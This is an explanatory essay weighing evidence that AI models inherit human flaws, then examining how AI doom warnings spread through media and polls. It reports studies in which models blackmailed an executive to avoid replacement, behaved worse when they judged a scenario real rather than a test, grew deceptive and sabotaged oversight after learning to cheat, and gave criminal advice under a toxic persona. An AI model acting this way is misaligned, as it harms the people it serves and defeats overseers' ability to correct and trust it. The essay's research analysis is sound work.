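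Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and the training led to broad misalignment in every case. One copy trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

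Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often recognise as a topic or a tone. From 2.1 million patterns, they picked out ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. They called the most powerful a "toxic persona". Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the misaligned copies behave better. In a related experiment, they rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers. In the notes it wrote before answering, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

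Vetter and colleagues traced such patterns back to human writing. They trained four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. These models gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of the test questions, while models trained on good advice almost never did. Strengthening a single pattern in an otherwise well-behaved copy of one of the four raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%. The team then searched a million web documents for text that activated the most harmful patterns, and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

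This is some of the best evidence for the inherited-flaws argument, because the villain persona appears to come from human writing. But training on text about tyrants evidently isn't enough to make a model act like one. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on those documents, the models did not reliably become misaligned. Question-and-answer pairs that another AI had written from the same content did misalign them. The pairs differed from the documents in both format and phrasing, so it isn't clear which mattered. Wang and colleagues similarly found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

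### Does a model that praises slavery want slaves?

A model that writes that AI should enslave humans is answering as if it wanted to enslave them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat whether such "as-if" descriptions justify talk of real intentions as a separate question. A single answer shows no persistence, so it can't establish that the model has a goal, even in MIRI's thin sense. This is particularly true when the question invites grand schemes, like the standard test question that asks what the model would do if it were ruler of the world.

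Other results also make a settled aim unlikely. Most answers from Vetter and colleagues' misaligned models did not count as misaligned. In one model, three patterns each produced a different kind of menace: a demand for worldwide worship, rigid rules about men and women, and calls for mass mobilisation. If the model had a single hidden ambition, its answers would probably agree more. Wang and colleagues also found that about 200 ordinary good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, whereas a deep-seated aim should be harder to suppress.

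However, suppressing an answer may not remove whatever produced it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that editing a model's numbers after the bad training left the disposition in place. Four unrelated kinds of bad data all acted through the same small set of internal directions, which existed before the bad training began. Blocking these directions throughout training worked better, cutting misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to an untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

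A model's statements can also be a poor guide to its behavior. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding tasks, the models didn't become broadly misaligned, but they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A model that never mentions enslaving humans might therefore be more dangerous to use than one that does. A model that is only playing a villain can also do real damage if it has access to a company's email.

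### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic tested that kind of access in 2025, in an experiment on what it calls agentic misalignment. It put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known version, the model was called Alex and had instructions to serve American interests. The emails it read showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace it that afternoon with a model that had the same outlook. They also showed that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

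Most of the models blackmailed him in at least some runs, though nobody had told them to. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after Anthropic added a little to the prompt, and then in 12% of runs.

The tests measured how often models chose harm over failure after Anthropic had deliberately removed the honest ways to succeed. The figures therefore don't show how often the models would blackmail someone in a real office. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was unreachable, and that anyone who replaced Kyle would agree with him. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, which found that the model "generally prefers advancing its self-preservation via ethical means". The models could always have accepted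 defeat, but in one demonstration an earlier Claude model listed that option and rejected it because it would mean failing in its mission.

Two variations help distinguish a human-like desire from fixation on a task. In one, the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans, but nobody was going to replace the model. Some models still misbehaved, and fixation on the goal is enough to explain that.

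In the other variation, the model had no assigned goal, and the company planned to replace it with a better version that had the same priorities. A system whose only aim was to get the job done should have favoured the replacement, but some models still misbehaved. Instrumental convergence explains this poorly, because the model's survival no longer served any goal in its instructions. The behaviour looks more like an imitation of a creature that wants to live. Neither variation required greed or a love of power to produce misbehaviour, although blackmail is a very human method.

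Anthropic also told Claude to decide whether it was in a test before it acted. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. That is awkward for anyone who wants to rely on tests, and it is what MIRI would expect from a system that behaves well while people are watching. It could also mean that the model treated an obvious test as a puzzle about good behaviour. (What a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its choice.)

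When Anthropic published these results, it knew of no such behaviour in real use. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, links to a company report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. An incident like these would support the inherited-flaws argument only if it showed signs of something like spite, greed or a desire to dominate. Agents in a test have a task and usually a score, so fixation on the task is the first explanation to consider. If it fits, the incident is stronger evidence for MIRI's argument about goals than for the claim that AI has our vices.

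### Where the blackmail came from

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) later investigated why Claude had resorted to blackmail. In the technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*, they considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the cause was largely a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of chats in which it used no tools, such as an email account. In an unfamiliar role, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves.

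On this account, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. One piece of evidence is that Claude behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though it had dropped the character post-training gave it. It still misbehaved often under its own name. Kutasov and colleagues think these expectations most likely came from science fiction.

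In a post on X quoted by Gulf News, Anthropic was less cautious and blamed the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) says this is, on one reading, the simplest possible explanation, since a model that predicts text would naturally continue a familiar plot.

If this explanation is right, Claude learned the behaviour from our stories about machines rather than from how we treat one another. The sceptics say that people who fear AI are really describing people, and in this case their fears may have helped to produce the behaviour they were afraid of. But the evidence is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues showed that adding stories about admirable AI improved Claude's behaviour, which doesn't prove that stories about evil AI had caused the problem, because a remedy can work without addressing the cause.

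### Doom stories as training data

A more direct test is to train several models from scratch and vary only the material about AI in their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* did this with four fairly small models. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents the AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

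Each model then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant could choose a good action or a bad one. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the assistant must design its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. The team had written artificial documents about the situations in the questions drawn from articles and similar sources, but not about those in the questions drawn from textbooks. The textbook questions therefore show whether the lessons carried over to new situations.

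| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories about bad AI did little harm. They raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. The stories about good AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

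Choosing at random would produce bad choices 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary text, at 45%, did only slightly better than chance, and it is hard to say that it preferred treachery. The filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, not just the frightening kind, so the improvement from 45% to 31% doesn't isolate the effect of doom stories. The team could afford to train each model only once and measured answers to two-choice questions rather than conduct.

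The team gave all four models the same post-training, then instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model that had read ordinary text still made bad choices on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the one that had read about good AI. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra stories about bad AI now did better than the one that had read ordinary text. The team suggests that meeting bad behaviour early may make it easier for post-training to target. The timing matters, because some models that read the bad stories only late in pretraining stayed worse after post-training.

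Adding good examples worked far better than removing the discussion, so these results don't support asking worried people to keep quiet. The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. Training a model on text about the danger can apparently help, provided the text also shows an AI handling it well. However, in the team's tests, this training didn't protect models against emergent misalignment.

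### Can training correct the faults?

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that models absorb their values in pretraining and that later correction is like "putting lipstick on a pig". This gives fatalists some support, but the essay contains no experiments, and it recommends teaching values from the start of training.

Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that some later training is superficial. They trained Claude on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in the tests, but this lowered its average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, the rate fell to 3%. Roger Dearnaley has proposed an AI narrator that would give similar explanations.

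They got about the same improvement from a very different set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. This set was 28 times smaller than one that used temptations like those in the tests to get a similar result. In another experiment, they trained Claude on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Models that started with better behaviour also still behaved better than the others when Anthropic trained them further with rewards.

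Anthropic publicly reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96% of the time. This is strong evidence against the idea that a fault learned in pretraining must last. But a perfect score can be misleading. Training on similar temptations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, though partly by teaching it to pass one kind of test, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

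Models that Anthropic trained after publishing the test might also have read about it, so Kutasov and colleagues used older models in their experiments. Even without that problem, a model with a clean record may still pose a small risk. A model that blackmails someone in 3% of cases has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 runs without doing so. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

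### Do stronger models behave worse?

The blackmail results from 2025 don't show a steady trend. Claude Opus rose from 51% in version 3 to 96% in version 4, and among OpenAI's models GPT-4o scored 15%, GPT-4.5 67% and GPT-4.1 80%. But Claude Sonnet scored 86%, 87%, 65% and 79% in four successive versions, and later Claude models scored zero. A low score may not reflect good character, since a weaker model might fail to notice that it could use the affair for blackmail.

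There are hints that these flaws grow with model size. Vetter and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemma models on the same harmful advice, and the larger one gave more misaligned answers in all three fields. In the medical experiment, the rates were 35% for the larger model and 27.5% for the smaller. However, the two models belonged to different generations, so size may not be the reason. *Alignment Pretraining* also cites earlier work suggesting that pretraining has a stronger influence on larger models, which would make inherited faults harder to correct. Its own experiment used models of only one size, far smaller than the leading systems.

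Even if the faults stay the same, each can do more damage as AI systems become more capable, which is Dearnaley's main worry. Total harm can also rise even as agents become less likely to cause harm on any given task, if people use them more. If agents do something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 tasks and people give them 10,000 tasks a day, there will be about one incident a day. If training cuts the rate to one in 100,000 but people give them ten million tasks a day, there will be about 100.

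### A verdict on each premise

| Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI acquires human faults | Mostly true. Some come from training text and others from the people who do the correcting. Models acquire human moral ideas too. |
| AI magnifies them | True in some cases, especially when the training data is inconsistent. It isn't a general law, and accurate data prevented it in the experiment with faces. |
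| The faults become lasting aims | Unproven. Models can take on a villain's character, but no experiment here shows a stable desire to kill or enslave people. |
| AI acts on them | True in contrived tests. Fixation on a task and imitation of stories about AI explain the blackmail better than greed or a love of power. |
| The faults grow with ability | Mixed evidence on how often models misbehave. The damage they can do clearly grows. |
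| Nobody can correct them | False for several specific faults in current models. Nobody knows whether the same methods would work on a superintelligence. |

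## Why pessimistic predictions spread

One resignation has reached a much larger audience than any of the experiments on inherited flaws. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote seven posts on X explaining why he was leaving. In the first, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

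Other counts support this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives 115 million views for Coxon on the day after he posted, and paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) gives 169 million by 13 September. The American Bazaar puts Sharma's post at over a million views. But X can count the same person more than once, so these figures don't show how many people saw the posts. Lichtenberg mistakenly reports the views as "over 100 million accounts".

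### What was different about Coxon's post

Lichtenberg exaggerates in calling Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote about "a whole series of interconnected crises" in a letter with footnotes and a poem at the end. PC Gamer mocked the letter's vagueness in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*. Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" is much easier to remember and repeat.

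paddo thinks the replies mattered more than the message. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, and two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed his account too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to voice it once they see others doing so. This is a good explanation of why the colleagues spoke up. It doesn't fully explain why so many strangers read what they wrote, because in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed an open letter about slowing AI development without causing anything like the same stir. (The letter asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, which is a less gripping message.)

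The public was also angrier with AI companies than it had been in 2024, largely because of data centres. According to Lichtenberg, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres when Leike resigned. By September 2026, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity bills, and at least 71% in two other polls opposed a data centre nearby. Someone angry about an electricity bill may share a post that accuses AI companies of recklessness, whatever they think about superintelligence. The timing fits only loosely, though. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March, when Sharma resigned.

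Chance and planning may both have played a part. Sceptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. The early attention could still have helped the thread spread, because small early advantages can grow. In a 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, more than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs and could download the ones they liked. Some were in one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The same song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

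Three resignations can't tell us which explanation is right, since they differed in all these ways at once.

### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this habit spreads belief in a danger. One person's warning makes the danger easier for others to call to mind, so it seems more plausible to them and they mention it too, which has the same effect on more people. People also repeat a warning to look caring, and some who privately doubt it join in or keep quiet so they don't look callous.

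Coxon's warning could easily have spread this way. His colleagues replied, newspapers reported the replies, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", which gave newspapers something else to report. A reader might have seen the claim in twenty articles that week. If all twenty were based on the same few posts on X, she had little more evidence after reading the last than after reading the first.

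Both true and false claims can spread from person to person. If someone on a beach shouts that a tsunami is coming, people will pass the warning on whether or not there is a wave. Lichtenberg makes this point about Coxon, noting that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Geoffrey Hinton. It also doesn't make him less credible.

A claim's popularity is better evidence that it is true when people can check it. A rumour that a bridge has collapsed soon stops spreading if the bridge is standing, because people can go and look. Nobody can check a prediction about superintelligence in this way.

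### When copying other people is rational

Kuran and Sunstein's theory relies partly on mental shortcuts and social pressure, but an information cascade can mislead even people who reason perfectly. In the standard model, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why.

Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. Anna, Ben and Carla each investigate it privately, and each has a 70% chance of finding evidence that points the right way. Anna announces her conclusion first. She has only her own evidence, so if it suggests danger, she says "danger".

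Ben hears her. If his evidence also suggests danger, he agrees. If it suggests safety, it exactly cancels Anna's, and we assume he then trusts his own. So if Ben says "danger" too, Carla can work out that he and Anna both found evidence of danger.

Carla's evidence suggests safety. Each piece of evidence for danger multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, and hers multiplies them by 0.3/0.7:

Odds of danger = (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 7/3

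This is a probability of 70%, so Carla should say "danger" and ignore what she found. David, who comes next, knows that Carla would have said "danger" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her and faces the same choice she did. He copies the others, and so does everyone after him. A thousand people may end up agreeing on the strength of what two of them found. Someone who watches all this without any evidence of her own should be about 84% sure that the danger is real, the same as after hearing only Anna and Ben.

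If the danger is imaginary, Anna and Ben have a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of both being misled and starting a false alarm. If they disagree, the odds return to even and the next two people start where Anna and Ben did. In the long run, about 16% of such crowds settle on the wrong answer. If 100 people had instead shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

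Carla should trust her own evidence if it is right more than about 84% of the time, because it outweighs Anna's and Ben's combined. She also has no reason to defer to them if Ben only copied Anna, since that leaves one piece of evidence on each side. So before deferring to a crowd, it helps to know how many of its members looked into the question themselves.

Hubinger, Marks and Benton have certainly studied the question, and they know far more about Anthropic's systems than nearly all of Coxon's readers. But they work for the same company and can discuss the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who investigated separately. The 790,000 people who liked Coxon's post add very little, since hardly any of them can have had private evidence about superintelligence. Social media also makes agreement look more widespread than it is. Everybody in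 the model announces a conclusion, but someone who reads a post on X, disagrees and scrolls on only adds to its view count.

### Bad news and unfamiliar dangers

Negative wording can give a message an advantage even before people start copying one another. Claire Robertson, Nicolas Pröllochs and colleagues measured this effect in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). They analysed about 105,000 headlines from the website Upworthy, which used to test several headlines for the same story by showing them to different visitors at random. The headlines had received about 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, or about 23 more clicks for a headline that would otherwise have received 1,000.

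This is a small effect, but an editor who tests every headline will keep choosing the gloomier one. It is also strong evidence that the wording affected the number of clicks, because the competing headlines led to the same story. Sad words attracted clicks, but words associated with fear slightly reduced them, so the result doesn't show that people like to be frightened. Upworthy was known for uplifting stories, so its readers may not be typical.

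Drew Spartz, a YouTuber who covers AI safety, made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that flopped at first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. This is one man's story about one video, and nobody tested the two titles on similar audiences at the same time. But it shows what creators learn from their viewing figures, and Spartz now makes more videos that tell stories about AI taking over the world.

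AI also has most of the features that make a danger frightening. *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic's summary of a decade of research, reported that people's fears depended heavily on two groups of qualities. He called the first dread, which is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The second is high when a danger is new, invisible and poorly understood. In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts, whose judgements followed annual deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

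In the article by Broad and Metz, James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says that people tolerate the risks they are used to, which is why they worry more about flying than driving. AI, he says, "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control". A superintelligence that kills everyone would rank near the top of both of Slovic's scales.

The fear can still be reasonable. Yearly deaths are a good measure of the danger from cars because cars kill similar numbers each year, but they are useless for a disaster that can happen only once. It is also reasonable to worry more about a danger that nobody could control or recover from. Dread doesn't determine what people worry about most, either. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below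 job losses and the effect on human relationships.

### How "within the next decade" became "by 2030"

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the original posts at length. Coxon wrote, without giving a probability, that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger replied that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", which runs until September 2036. In a second post, he added that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence.

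Some journalists kept these claims apart. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, for example, quotes Coxon's date and then gives Hubinger's estimate correctly. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens by saying that three researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but quotes Hubinger accurately a few lines later. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, a CNN wire story, says Hubinger put the chance at under 10%, perhaps because somebody misread the ">" sign. The Irish Times combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributes both to a "whistleblower", a term that fits Coxon better than Hubinger.

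| Version | Probability | Deadline | Who is said to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | none | end of the decade | people building AI |
| Hubinger's post | over 10% | within the next decade | Hubinger |
| Mint | over 10% | over the next decade | Hubinger |
| Axios, opening line | none | this decade | three Anthropic researchers |
| Scripps News | under 10% | over the next decade | Hubinger |
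| The Irish Times | over 10% | by 2030 | a "whistleblower" |

Nobody in these exchanges gave a figure of over 10% by 2030. Shendruk's article on extinction estimates contains the same mistake, as does the summary attached to paddo's post, which has "over 10% this decade" although the post itself quotes Hubinger correctly.

The merged version more than doubles Hubinger's estimate. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the risk in the first four is 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4%. If the risk were 10% in four years and continued at the same rate, it would reach 1 − 0.9^2.5, or about 23%, in ten. Hubinger worries about machines that don't exist yet, so he probably thinks the risk is lower in the early years, which would put the first four below 4%.

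The Scripps News error shows that retelling doesn't always exaggerate. But "10% by 2030" is shorter and more alarming than two separate claims by two people, and the word "decade" makes the mistake easy. Headlines can also change the meaning of a quotation that the article gets right. For example, Cal Newport quotes Hubinger's estimate accurately, but under the title *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

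The reassuring parts of Coxon's message mostly did not spread. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, whose headline includes "by 2030", reports that he told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction". He also wrote in his thread that he was optimistic about the potential for coordination and that pacing agreements between American companies had become more viable. He doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, but he was asking people to act. Someone who saw only the sentence about everyone dying could easily have taken him for a fatalist.

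### Paid campaigns

Several organisations pay to spread warnings like those in Coxon's thread. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. An episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. One video from these collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

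The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit that warns about AI, has funded 30 media projects since last year and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators on condition that 60% of their work was about AI's effects on society, a topic that could include job losses as well as extinction. Sponsored creators may still disagree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

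Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump fund the opposing side through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. These groups label people who worry about AI safety "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. One super PAC, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's programme would take over 80 years to spend as much, but the safety movement's wealthy donors had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

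David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Sponsored videos warning about AI reach millions of people, but view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The movement's own marketing specialists also found existential risk at the bottom of the public's list of worries.

### What exposure does to people's beliefs

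Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of such messages in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people saw headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, at least in the short term.

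People can become more worried about AI without reading a prediction of doom. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, researchers gave 170 Americans a short article about either social networks where AI agents talk to one another or ordinary uses of AI. Those who read about the networks saw AI as more of an existential threat, and most of the difference came from heavy users of AI. If unfamiliarity were the main source of fear, heavy users should have reacted least. The sample is small, though, especially once it is split into heavy and light users.

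In a longer and more direct encounter at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies could carry on "largely unimpeded".

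The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the effect. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject. Of these, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it, though two people are too few to establish a trend. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard the arguments before and made up their minds.

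This audience had chosen to attend a talk about everyone dying, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when answering anonymously. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two people who analysed the results. The survey question was conditional, so the answers aren't unconditional forecasts.

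The newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. About an hour is enough to understand an argument but rarely enough to learn what its best critics say, so the newcomers may well have become confident too quickly. Their greater worry could still be justified, because people who learn about a real danger for the first time ought to change their minds more than people who already knew about it.

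### Do most people expect doom?

A majority of Americans seem to think AI is likely to destroy humanity. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News, 53% called this "somewhat" or "very" likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano concluded in *P(doom) versus AI optimism* that most people reject such views.

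Part of the difference comes from the questions. Guingrich and Graziano asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", which is about a feeling, whereas YouGov asked people to judge likelihood. A person can think something terrible is somewhat likely without worrying about it. "Somewhat likely" is also vague. One respondent might use it for a 60% chance and another for 15%, so the poll doesn't show that 53% of Americans think doom is the most likely result.

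The dates and samples differ too. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Guingrich and Graziano questioned 402 people in June 2023, more than two years before the YouGov poll. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had one of two randomly assigned groups talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes first. People who sign up for online studies are probably more comfortable with technology than average, and in this study, participants who were more comfortable with technology had a more positive view of AI.

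Later polls show how much the wording matters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico in the week after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano, June 2023 | agreement that "I worry that AI will take over the world" | most disagreed |
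| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | how likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | concern about a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

A journalist could use the Politico poll to report that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear extinction, depending on whether she counted only those who answered "almost certain", added those who answered "significant", or also added those who answered "moderate". The events of September may have led more people to fear extinction, as SmarterArticles infers from the 63%, but comparing that figure with the earlier 53% can't show this because the two came from different questions.

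YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports answers to the same question in 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. News about AI reached both groups, so the news alone doesn't explain why only liberals became more worried. People may be partly following the views of others on their political side.

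Most people who worry about AI don't necessarily have a rebellious superintelligence in mind. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. The public also doesn't behave as if it expected to die. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. AI's absence from the 16 worries in a March Gallup survey, which SmarterArticles also cites, is weak evidence because respondents couldn't choose a worry that wasn't listed.

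Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who were more agreeable, sociable and socially competent, had higher self-esteem or knew more about technology tended to view AI's effect on society more favourably, while lonelier and more neurotic people tended to view it less favourably. Hedrih reports the direction of these links but not their size, so they could be weak. With 402 participants, a correlation of 0.1 would be statistically significant but would account for only 1% of the variation in people's views. It's also unclear whether the loneliness or the gloom about AI came first.

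## What happens to doom beliefs in online communities

Someone who worries about AI can easily find thousands of people online who share that worry. On a forum devoted to the subject, the average estimate of the probability of doom can rise for years as people join and leave, even if no new evidence appears and no member changes their mind.

### How the average rises without new evidence

Suppose a forum has 100 members. Fifty put the chance of doom at 10%, thirty put it at 30% and twenty put it at 70%, so the average is 28%. Over the next year, 25 of the least worried members get bored and leave, and 25 newcomers who put the chance at 70% replace them. The average rises to 43%, even though no one has changed their estimate. A visitor who compared the two averages might wrongly think that the members had discovered something alarming.

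Discussion can then push people further in the direction they already lean, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a 1970 experiment, David Myers and George Bishop sorted American high-school students by how racially prejudiced they were, and had like-minded students discuss racial issues together. Afterwards, the less prejudiced groups were even less prejudiced, and the more prejudiced groups were even more so. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found something similar in 2005 with about 60 adults from two Colorado cities. Groups from liberal Boulder became more supportive of an international treaty on global warming after discussing it, while groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more opposed. Members of each group also agreed with one another more than before, even when they gave their opinions privately.

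Members of an online community can become more confident in doom without any social pressure. Suppose six people on a forum each know three arguments that AI will kill us and one that it won't, and no two of them know the same ones. After they share them all, each knows 18 arguments for doom and six against, so the margin grows from two to 12 and they all become more confident. This would be reasonable if they had come across their arguments at random. But if they joined the forum because they found the case for doom convincing, people who never joined probably know many of the best counterarguments.

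Members also defer to people they respect, which is often sensible on a technical subject. But when a newcomer adopts Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate and reports it as her own, it looks as though two people reached it independently, which can start an information cascade. Pessimism may also raise a member's status, since a group that admires people who face hard truths can see a high estimate as brave and a low one as wishful thinking.

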